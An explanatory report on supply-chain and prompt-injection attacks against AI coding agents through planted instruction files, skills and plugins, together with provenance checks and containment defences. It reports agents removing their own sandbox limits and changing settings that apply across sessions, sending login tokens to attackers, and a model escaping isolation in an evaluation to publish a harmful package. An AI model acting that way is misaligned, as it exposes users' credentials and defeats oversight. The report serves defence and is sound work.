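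Field Effect traced the download to a site that other researchers had linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, but it did not establish that this user had read one. If the user had, this would be the closest real case to the subject of this report, in which a person finds a guide online and gives it to an agent, which then does the damage. Field Effect also warns that such attacks are hard to detect because coding agents routinely download files and run scripts.

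Agents can also be exposed to malware by following genuine documents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of documentation files written for AI systems. Researchers found files on 120 web domains with references that nobody had claimed, so an attacker could have claimed them and supplied malware. The researchers instead supplied harmless test packages that reported back when installed. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that these signals showed coding agents were responsible for some of the installations. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, blamed agents for treating vendors' documentation as "ground truth". This was a test rather than an attack, but it happened on real company networks, and the error was in documents that users had good reason to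 trust.

### The planted AGENTS.md

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case where an agent acted on a planted file without anyone asking it to. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started work, and the agent treated the file as its project's directions.

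Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but it has no evidence that this happened to the customer. When the news site BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they displayed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

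Forever Security then ran the planted file in an isolated virtual machine with OpenAI's Codex. The agent changed its own settings, then installed the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any folder, would run the attacker's command. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute for the package, and Forever Security ran the real one only once.

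It isn't clear how much damage the original file could have done. David notes that the malware campaign behind the package targets Windows, but the file relied on a macOS feature.

The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code. In about half of the attempts, the agent changed a setting so that its requests and the user's login token went to a server the researchers controlled. Markovic reports that Claude Code was much harder to fool than Codex, and that it normally asks a person to approve such a change. The two products' rates can't be fairly compared, because Codex was following a real attacker's file and Claude Code was following one the researchers wrote.

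In one step of the Codex attack, the agent started a second session without its usual approval prompts and sandbox. Published accounts differ on why. According to David, the agent was following an instruction in the file. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the sandbox had blocked the installation, and quotes Forever Security as saying that the model chose to run without limits. By this account, the agent removed its own limits to finish the job, much as the agent in Hossain and Mahmud's earlier incident gave itself permission to write a file.

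Forever Security is too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic when it argues that they have nothing to fix because the agents were following an instruction file as designed. A harness could refuse to let an agent start a less restricted copy of itself, or could require a person's approval for any change that affects every future session. Forever Security is right, though, that a Downloads folder shouldn't be trusted like a project folder. It found agents running in Downloads at about half of its customers, but those customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all users do this.

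### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, attackers used configuration files to reach developers' computers on a larger scale. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm (malware that spreads itself) that stole developers' credentials and used them to add harmful files to their projects. In one case, it altered five projects in 49 seconds. SafeDep found the files in more than 120 repositories, including an official Microsoft one.

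The files made Claude Code and Gemini CLI run the malware at the start of a session, and made the editor VS Code run it when the user opened the folder. Only the file for Cursor depended on the agent following a written instruction to run the malware as part of project setup.

A better model might refuse Cursor's written instruction, but it can't refuse a command that the harness runs before the model reads anything. The user's main protection is a prompt asking whether to trust the folder. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that most of these tools display one the first time, but that developers tend to click through it without reading. So the original report's claim that the malware needs no further interaction is slightly too strong.

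On 11 June, eight days after the attack, 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts still contained the live malware, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to organisations with a security team. As with ClawHub, these numbers count possible sources of infection rather than people infected.

Other attackers have used the same kind of file. Google Cloud describes a file in a supposed coding challenge that led to harmful code when someone opened the project. After someone submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March, no security engine detected it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, later confirmed it was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

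### Did any attack use a security guide or loosen an agent's limits?

None of these investigations traced an attack to a security guide. The nearest examples are the site linked to fake troubleshooting guides and some fake security-scanning skills that Koi found on ClawHub by 16 February. The fake scanners show that attackers already try to exploit people's wish for protection. Koi's own remedy was a scanning skill that agents could install from ClawHub, and a user comparing descriptions would have had trouble telling it from the fakes.

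Several attacks changed an agent's settings or memory. *ClawdPwned* lists a skill that planted the attacker's content in the agent's memory. Tenable reports that Miasma and the worm it came from searched infected computers for agents' settings and added a command that would run at the start of every session. This malware was already running on the computer and changed the settings directly, so the attack did not depend on the agent following instructions in a document.

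These changes gave the attacker a lasting foothold but didn't expand what the agent was allowed to do. The second Codex session is known to have removed limits only in Forever Security's tests, where Codex changed its settings before installing the package. On the customer's computer, the company stopped the agent before the package's code ran. The customer's settings may already have changed by then, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

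There is no confirmed case outside a test in which an agent followed a document and ended up less contained. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the companies behind these reports were looking for malware, known malicious packages and connections to attackers' servers. A guide that gives an agent too much access may involve none of these, and the logs would show only an agent making changes that its user requested.

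## What can provenance checks prove about a guide?

Provenance checks can show that a guide is the exact text somebody reviewed, or that it came from a particular website, account or code repository. They can't show that its advice is good. Each check also has gaps, and the only one that ensures a guide matches the reviewed text also blocks updates to the guide.

An invented example makes the checks easier to compare. Suppose the gardening club's secretary gives up on the general office template and chooses a guide by Harbour, a two-person security group that publishes at harbour.example. Version 3 of the guide let agents read the computer's saved passwords, and version 4 corrects this. The secretary reads version 4 on Sunday and asks the agent to fetch and apply it on Monday. Any of these five events could interfere:

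- An outsider alters the page, either on Harbour's server or on its way to the agent.
- The agent fetches a guide from a lookalike address, harbour-guides.example, which belongs to somebody else.
- An attacker takes over the account that Harbour uses to publish.
- The agent receives version 3.
- Harbour itself edits the guide after the secretary has read it.

### An encrypted connection to a known domain

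When the agent opens an address that begins with https, its software goes through four steps:

1. It receives a certificate from the server, which names harbour.example and contains a public key.
2. It checks that a certificate authority it trusts has signed the certificate. The authority should issue one only to somebody who controls the domain.
3. It makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key.
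4. It agrees on temporary secret keys with the server, which encrypt the page and expose any change made on the way.

The secretary then knows that the text came from whoever controls harbour.example at that moment. If an intruder has edited the page on the server, the agent will still receive the edited page over a secure connection. The owner of harbour-guides.example can also get a valid certificate for that name, so a secure connection helps the secretary spot the lookalike only if the secretary already knows the right address.

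A domain is even weaker evidence when many people share it. Anyone can publish on github.com, so a secure connection to that site doesn't show who wrote a file there. A March 2026 draft on the site of the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, addresses this by giving each skill a "trust root". This can be a whole domain or a single organisation's section of GitHub, and the agent must reject a skill from outside it. However, an impostor could declare a different trust root, so the user still has to know the right one.

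### A pinned digest

A digest identifies a guide by its text instead of by the server it came from. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different result. Finding another file with the same digest as version 4 by brute force would take about 2^256 attempts, which isn't feasible. If Harbour prepared a harmless and a harmful version together, it would need only about 2^128 attempts to make their digests match, but that isn't feasible either.

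The secretary's software pins the guide on Sunday by computing and storing the guide's digest. On Monday, the harness downloads the guide, computes the digest again and stops unless the two digests match. This catches every change since Sunday, including corrections the secretary would have wanted.

The pin needs to come from the secretary's own review. If the harness downloads the digest along with the guide, anyone who can replace the guide can usually replace the digest too. A draft standard for publishing skills can have this weakness. It has a website list its skills in an index, with an address and a digest for each. *Ship agent skills like packages*, a how-to from the software consultancy Evil Martians, explains that an installer must refuse any file that doesn't match its digest. The files may be on a different site from the index, and then the digest protects users if somebody alters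 the files there. But the how-to recommends serving both from one site so that they never disagree. This prevents failed installations, but an intruder on that site could change a file and its digest together.

Digests also change for harmless reasons. Evil Martians warns that packing the same skill into an archive twice can produce two different digests, because the archive records details such as file order and dates. An adapted copy always has a different digest from the original, so comparing digests could show that ara.so's rewrite of SlowMist's guide differs from the original, but not whether the differences matter.

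### A signature

A signature lets Harbour approve new versions without every reader having to pin each one. Harbour makes a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Harbour's software computes each version's digest and signs it with the private key. The secretary's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the downloaded file. As long as the cryptography is secure, a match proves that somebody with Harbour's private key signed exactly this text.

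A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the guide, but that person could have stolen the key. Whoever checks the signature also needs the publisher's genuine public key beforehand, because the owner of a lookalike site can sign a guide with a different key. An ordinary signature doesn't expire when a better version appears, so an outdated guide would still pass.

The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own products. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers every file in a skill's folder. To check it, users download NVIDIA's certificate, install a verification program and run it on the folder. They get the certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills, so someone who took over the repository could replace both. Users who already had the genuine certificate would notice, but new users might not.

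The documentation also recommends a strict check, which fails if anyone has added an unsigned file to the folder, but the example in NVIDIA's announcement ignores such files. The signed files would still be genuine, but an agent could come across an extra file that NVIDIA never approved. The larger limit, in NVIDIA's words, is that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### A signature tied to an account

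Private keys are a burden for small publishers, who have to store them safely for years. Sigstore, a signing service, replaces the long-lived key with an account, such as an email address or a GitHub login. Sigstore's *Security model* sets out the process, which for Harbour would go like this:

1. Harbour's signing program creates a temporary pair of keys, which exist only in memory.
2. Harbour logs in, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to Harbour's account.
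3. The program signs the guide before the certificate expires.
4. It stores the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, as proof that the signing happened in time.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes how software can check such a signature, using the example of agent cards, which are documents that describe an agent. The software verifies the signature against the certificate, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and confirms that the signing is in the log. Without the signer comparison, a signature from any account would pass.

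Publishing accounts are easy to get. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Isolation failed during a security evaluation, and the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet. It got around email and phone verification to register an account on PyPI, then published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems. A signature from that account would have correctly identified the publisher, but it would have helped only users who knew which publisher to expect.

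Sigstore can't prevent a takeover of Harbour's account either. According to Sigstore's *Security Model*, the Fulcio service accepts a valid login as sufficient "proof of ownership" of an email address. An attacker who can log in as Harbour can therefore sign a harmful guide.

However, the attacker can't do this secretly. Fulcio has to publish every certificate in a log, and software that checks signatures must reject any certificate that isn't there. Harbour can therefore discover the false signature, but only if it checks the log. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor the log for their own identities and to turn on two-factor authentication. If Harbour checks once a week, the club's agent could apply the harmful guide several days before anyone notices.

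Users also have to trust Fulcio. PyPI's *security model* compares this to the trust that web users place in certificate authorities, and describes it as a tradeoff for not having to manage long-lived keys.

### A build attestation

Suppose Harbour writes its guide in a GitHub repository, and an automated workflow turns the text into the published page. The build service signs an attestation, a statement listing the page's digest and the repository, workflow and commit (the saved version of the source) used to build the page. The secretary's software verifies the signature, checks that the digest matches the page and confirms that the repository is Harbour's.

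SLSA, a specification for these statements, grades builds from Level 0, which offers no guarantees, to Level 3. According to SLSA's *Build Track*, higher levels give more confidence that nobody has tampered with the software and that users can trace it to its source. At Level 1 a statement exists, at Level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at Level 3 the service also protects its signing keys from the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds separate levels for the history of the source.

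PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. One follows SLSA, and the other records which trusted publisher uploaded the release. A trusted publisher is a specific workflow in a specific repository that a project has authorised to upload its releases. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that this gives PyPI a machine identity it can verify and removes the need for long-lived passwords. npm offers similar attestations.

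Attackers once uploaded malicious releases of a Python project directly to PyPI. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users would have noticed something odd if the project had published attestations and users had recorded them in a lock file, which lists the exact packages to install. The malicious releases wouldn't have come from the project's usual workflow, so they wouldn't have matched the recorded attestations.

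But if the attackers had been able to change the project's repository, the workflow would have produced a genuine attestation for their code. The same applies to Harbour's guide. Building a page of text is trivial, so the main benefit for the secretary would be the link to the commit, which shows what changed and under whose account.

### Protection against old versions

Version 3 of Harbour's guide has a genuine signature and a genuine attestation, but applying it would expose the club's passwords. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for delivering software updates, is designed to prevent this. Harbour would publish four small signed files alongside its guide:

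- The root file lists the keys that Harbour uses for each of the other files.
- The targets file lists the current guide with its length and digest.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file.
- The timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. It expires quickly, perhaps after a day, so Harbour has to keep signing new ones.

The secretary's software must start with a genuine root file. At each update, it first looks for a newer root file, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. It checks that each has a valid signature, has not expired and has a version number no lower than the previous one. Finally, it downloads the guide and compares its length and digest with those listed in the targets file.

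If an attacker replays last month's files, which list version 3 as current, the software rejects them because their numbers are too low or the timestamp has expired. The attacker can't hide a new version for long either, because blocking the updates also blocks the fresh timestamps. New users have less protection. Their software has no earlier numbers to compare against, so an attacker could give them old files until the timestamp in those files expired.

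TUF can also limit the damage from a takeover by requiring several signatures. If Harbour's two members keep separate keys offline and both must sign the targets file, an attacker who controls the website can't publish a new guide that passes verification. This setup is more work for two people than putting a page online, and if the timestamp expired, no reader could get updates.

### How the checks handle the five events

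The table shows which events each check would catch, assuming the secretary's software performs the check correctly and the secretary reviewed the genuine version 4.

| Check | Altered page | Lookalike name | Account takeover | Old version | Edit after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | In transit only | If the user knows the domain | No | No | No |
| Pinned digest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
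| Signature with a long-lived key | Yes | If the user has the right key | If the attacker lacks the key | No | No |
| Signature tied to an account | Yes | If the user knows the account | No, but the log shows it | No | No |
| Build attestation | Yes | If the user knows the repository | If the attacker can't change the repository | No | No, but it identifies the commit |
| The Update Framework | Yes | If the user has the right root file | If the attacker lacks enough keys | Yes, except briefly for new users | No |

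The pinned digest has the best results in the table because it compares the guide with what the secretary read, while the other checks compare it with what Harbour, or somebody using its account or keys, has approved. But the pin also rejects version 5, so any flaw in version 4 will remain.

The results in the lookalike column depend on what the user already knew. PyPI flags possible typosquatting when somebody creates a project, but guides have no central registry that could do the same. A person who searches for an OpenClaw guide and has never heard of SlowMist has no key, account or repository to check the result against.

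### Why is it hard to pin a page that keeps changing?

A pin works well for a document that the agent fetches once. If the agent fetches a page repeatedly, as Moltbook's agents do, the pin fails as soon as the publisher changes anything. Evil Martians describes two options for skill publishers. They can link to a fixed version, which never receives corrections ("stale-but-valid"), or to the latest version, which stops matching its digest at the next edit ("fresh-but-broken"). Evil Martians avoids this choice by copying each skill to its own site and recalculating the digest in the same step. Readers then get updates that match their digests, but the company acknowledges that these include any harmful change that reaches the source.

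Ordinary web pages are even harder to pin than skills. An update to a menu or a date can change the digest while the advice stays the same. Some sites also offer agents a plain-text version, so the agent may receive a different file from the one the secretary saw in the browser. Harbour could solve both problems by publishing the guide as a separate file, which would let the secretary review exactly what the agent will read.

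A signed update channel such as TUF would make updates safer to accept. The agent could verify that version 5 came from Harbour and was current, but not whether the secretary would agree with it. It is probably best to combine the channel with a pin. When version 5 appears on the channel, the pin keeps version 4 in force while the harness shows the secretary what has changed. If the secretary approves, the harness moves the pin to version 5.

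If version 5 fixes an urgent problem, this arrangement leaves the club exposed until the secretary reads the new version. Harbour could reduce the delay by publishing its limits as a structured list instead of prose. The harness could then automatically apply an update that only removed access, and wait for approval before granting any. Even removing access can stop the agent from doing its job, and this design is a suggestion, not an existing product.

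GitHub (2026) has built part of this into its command-line tool. Users can pin a skill to a release or a commit, and the tool skips pinned skills during updates. For the others, it compares digests to check whether their contents have changed. It stores a skill's source and digest inside the SKILL.md file, so they stay with any copy. This helps users keep track of their skills, but anyone who edits a copy could edit that information too.

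Publishers can also lock a release so that even an administrator can't change it. If somebody takes over the repository, people who pinned that release are protected only if it was safe to begin with and the software that installs it respects the pin. GitHub overstates this protection when it describes them as "fully protected".

### Plugin4Shell: four agents that didn't check the pin

Marketplaces pin plugins, which are add-ons for an agent, to a reviewed commit so that the code can't change later. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore get different code installed while the agent still reported the pinned version.

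An attacker needed control of the repository, which is realistic. AIR reports that repository takeovers had already hijacked 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so users could be affected without doing anything.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the missing check as a single line that identifies which commit the downloaded files belong to and stops the agent if that commit isn't the pinned one. Only the agents' developers could add this, because the marketplace is no longer involved when the agent fetches the code. AIR says that a marketplace could reduce the risk by restricting where plugins are hosted, but that this wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

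Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

AIR sells its own marketplace and filter for agent add-ons, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws. But Codex's changelog lists a change to verify plugin versions, which supports AIR's account. GitHub Copilot's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

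Users had little chance of learning about the problem before September. Digital Matters found that Anthropic's release notes for the fixed version mentioned things like scrolling and dropped connections, but not the missing check. As of 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track flaws. People who updated Claude Code only when the release notes mentioned a security fix would have had no reason to install that version.

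A pin on a security guide would fail in the same way as one on a plugin if nothing compared the digests. The secretary might save the digest in AGENTS.md and ask the agent to check it, but that would be only a written rule. The harness should compare the digests, as Shan concluded for signatures. It can then block a mismatched guide before the model reads it, much as Bagmar and Saraf's program blocks a suspicious package.

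### What is signed and checked in late 2026?

Provenance checks are much further along for packages than for agents' instructions, but most package uploads still lack an attestation. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included one and more than 20% came through trusted publishing. The 17% is roughly 660,000 of the year's more than 3.9 million new files. PyPI's attestations depend on trusted publishing, so up to 85% of the uploads that could have included one did. The main obstacle is therefore that most uploads don't come through trusted publishing. These are shares of uploads, so they don't show how often users install a package with an attestation.

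The analyst firm RedMonk describes trusted publishing and provenance as "becoming table stakes across every major ecosystem" after a year of attacks on registries. There seems to be no published figure for npm comparable to PyPI's.

The checks on a skill depend on how the user installs it. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* confirms that the discovery index, which makes a digest check compulsory, is still a draft. Evil Martians offers four ways to install its skills, and only one checks the digest before saving anything. The other three have their own advantages, such as installing directly from a repository the user can read, so people have good reasons to choose them.

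GitHub warns users that it has not verified the skills they install through its tool and that these may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts, so it recommends reading them first. NVIDIA calls its signing a public experiment, and says that many registries can identify who uploaded a file but far fewer let developers verify the file after download. NVIDIA's signatures protect users only if they run the verification program or build it into an automated process.

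Plugins and tool servers, the programs that give agents extra tools, have had even less provenance support. *agent-supply-chain* (2026), a skill in one of GitHub's collections, reports that they have no equivalent of npm provenance, Sigstore or SLSA. It recommends recording the digests of a plugin's files and comparing them later. This can reveal accidental changes and careless tampering, but if the list of digests stays in the plugin's folder, an attacker who changes the files can also change the list. Because the check is itself a skill, it also depends on the agent deciding to run it.

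Red Hat's system for agent cards verifies each card automatically as part of its regular cycle, so no person or model has to trigger the check. The method isn't specific to agent cards, so a harness could verify a security guide the same way if the publisher signed it.

None of these schemes covers AGENTS.md. A project's owner can sign the commit that contains the file, but coding tools don't appear to require a valid signature before loading it. A planted file like the one in Forever Security's case can therefore load like any other.

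## What protects an agent when a genuine guide is wrong or its author is compromised?

A valid signature wouldn't stop the gardening club's agent from applying version 3 of Harbour's guide, which exposed saved passwords, or a harmful version published from a stolen account. Protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do with bad advice. An organisation can keep the settings out of the agent's reach, have a person approve each change, isolate the agent, or track where its information came from, though each of these measures has drawbacks.

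### Settings the agent cannot write

The most direct protection is to store important settings where the agent's account has no permission to write. An agent following version 3 would then be unable to open up access to the saved passwords. Several makers of coding agents now support this through policies that only an administrator can set.

Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes such a policy for Claude Code. The policy overrides user and project settings, although for a few settings a stricter lower-level value still applies. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which Codex users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session, so limits that matter for containment belong among the requirements. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Cortex Code.

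| Agent | Where the policy is | What users can still change | A documented gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's servers, a device-management profile or a system file | They can add to some lists of permitted actions, unless the administrator locks them | The policy doesn't apply to other tools on the machine |
| Codex | OpenAI's servers, a macOS profile or a system file | Defaults, but not requirements | Codex runs without the cloud policy if it can't fetch it and has no valid copy |
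| Cortex Code | A system file | Only what the documentation lists as exceptions | The desktop version doesn't enforce restrictions on accounts |

In Claude Code, an agent applying a guide that can't remove a managed prohibition may still be able to add a permission that the administrator never considered. The administrator can prevent this with a lock that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from outside the managed policy, including the user's own prohibitions. With the lock on, if a good guide led the agent to save new prohibitions in the user's settings file, they would have no effect until the administrator copied them into the policy. Codex avoids part of this problem because the command rules in its requirements can only forbid a command or require approval, and the strictest rule applies.

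The products also differ in what they do when a policy is damaged. If Claude Code can't parse its policy file, it refuses to start. If it can't read a list of prohibited actions, it withholds the permissions listed beside it, so the permissions never apply without the restrictions. Codex is less strict about its cloud policy, as the table shows, so an organisation that depends on that policy would be safer keeping a copy in the system file.

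These policies offer little protection when the agent has administrator rights. Anthropic notes that a developer who is an administrator can edit the policy, and an agent running under that developer's account could presumably do the same. SlowMist's guide assumes the agent runs as root, so a policy file on the same machine would do little to protect the guide's users.

Vendors designed these policies for organisations, but a system file also works on a single computer. The gardening club's secretary could write the policy from an administrator account and run the agent from an ordinary one. Knowing what to put in the policy is harder. The secretary went looking for a guide because they didn't know.

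### Approving the exact change

When a setting has to change for the agent to be useful, the agent can propose the change and a person can approve it before it takes effect. This works only if people read what they approve. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. A perfectly careful user would approve 93% of requests if only 7% deserved refusal, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The declining attention is more worrying, since a long guide can produce dozens of requests in one sitting.

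Flowsh is an experimental command line for agents, designed to ask the user for approval less often. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and websites the command drew on, and holds any file changes in a temporary layer. If the changes are safe under its policy, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve or reject them as a group. It can't undo a network request, so it blocks unsafe ones before they are sent, and the agent can ask for permission to try again.

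Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks and 89 command-line tasks, running each three times. They compared it with a lax sandbox that asked for approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| | Lax sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Approvals per completed command-line task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed | 96% | 88% |
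| Command-line tasks completed | 78% | 68% |

In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first approval request was for the harmful action itself, so the user wouldn't have been tired from answering earlier requests. But the approver in these tests was a simulation that always refused the attacker's actions and allowed everything else, so the results show how often Flowsh requests approval but not how well people would respond. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified whether the extra information about a command's effects improves people's decisions.

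When an agent asks to apply a security guide, the user should see the old and new value of each setting, not just a list of affected files. The harness should take these values from the files, because the agent's own report can be wrong. A secretary who saw that saved passwords were about to change from "blocked" to "allowed" would probably object, but might not recognise a dangerous change to an obscure network setting.

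In Flowsh, users approve all of a command's changes together, because applying only some of them can leave files inconsistent with each other. The drawback is that if a guide leads to fifteen sensible changes and one bad one in a single command, a hurried user may accept the bad one because the rest look sensible. Smaller groups would be easier to judge, but they would bring back the repeated prompts that wear people down.

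A model can also review an agent's requests. OpenAI lets administrators require automatic review of Codex's requests and supply a policy for the reviewer. People then don't have to answer the prompts themselves, but Kim and colleagues point out that models make mistakes too, so automatic review can't guarantee security.

The agent must be unable to skip the review of the changes, whoever carries it out. IMDA advises enforcing approval through the system, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. It also recommends testing this by telling the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it pauses, shows what it will delete and accepts a refusal.

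### Isolation

Isolation limits the harm when an agent follows bad advice and nobody notices. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that the enforced boundary around an agent determines how far an undetected bad instruction can spread. Its example is a research agent that can retrieve documents and write notes but has no messaging tools or credentials. A bad instruction could spoil the notes, but the agent would have no tool for emailing them.

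According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent is partly isolated by default. It starts with network access off, and on the user's computer the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. In Kao and colleagues' README study, a network block stopped one agent from sending out a private file.

OpenClaw users have to set up more of their protection themselves. IMDA recommends running the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, and warns that a basic container may not be enough because it shares parts of the host system. It also recommends routing outgoing connections through a proxy that limits which services the agent can contact. The proxy can also hold the real credentials, so that the agent sends a placeholder with each request and the proxy replaces it with the real credential. If a guide then led the agent to publish its stored credentials,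 the agent would reveal only placeholders.

Kim and colleagues' experiment also shows the drawbacks of isolation. In a second set of runs, nobody was available to approve actions, so each system either allowed or blocked them. The standard sandbox imitated Claude Code's profiles, with protected configuration files and access to commonly used websites. The strict one made the files read-only and allowed the command line to contact only package registries.

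| Protection | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94% | 78% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 65% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 59% | 62% | 0 of 40 |

Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. The 51 successes therefore show what the lax sandbox permits, not how often GPT-6.2 Sol would obey that text. The assumption is pessimistic for most attacks but reasonable for a security guide, because the user has asked the agent to follow it.

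All three successes against the standard sandbox came from the same attack, which changed a code editor's configuration file. Protecting a list of important files works only if the list is complete.

Isolation also can't prevent misuse of the access a task needs. Even with minimum permissions, the gardening club's agent can read the members' list and contact three hosts, so a bad guide could make it send the list to the wrong one.

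### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the plan

The remaining approach tracks origin inside the agent, so that text from an untrusted page can inform an answer but can't authorise an action. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, added checks on the data that pass between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the secretary asks the agent to find the date of the next meeting in the chair's latest email and send it to the members:

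1. A privileged model, which sees the secretary's request but not the email, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to the members.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, still without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter tags the date with where it came from and who may read it.
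5. Before the program sends anything, a policy examines the action, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the members' list to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The email can still supply a false date. If a false value would be dangerous, as with a recipient's address, the policy has to refuse values from untrusted sources.

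### How FIDES labels what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result. If the secretary and treasurer may read one document, and the treasurer and chair may read the other, only the treasurer may read a summary of both.

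With the same request from the secretary, FIDES proceeds as follows:

1. The request starts with the label T.
2. The agent fetches the email, whose text has the label U. The harness stores the text under a variable name and shows the model only the name, so the model's context remains trusted.
3. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or ask a separate model without tools to extract the date from it. The harness stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
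4. If the main model needs to see the text itself, it can open the variable, but its context is then untrusted.
5. Before each action, the harness compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context.

FIDES can also make an exception for answers that carry very little information. A yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email is unlikely to contain a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

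FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in how it plans. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance, including any branches, while FIDES chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. This makes FIDES more flexible, but it can use far more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used about 30 times as many.

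### How much usefulness is lost?

Both designs stop nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy and none with it, after they examined three apparent successes by hand and ruled them out. The policy is therefore needed to stop the remaining attacks, but it also blocks legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

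| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o misusing the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

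Published accounts of CaMeL's usefulness seem to conflict. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), it completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

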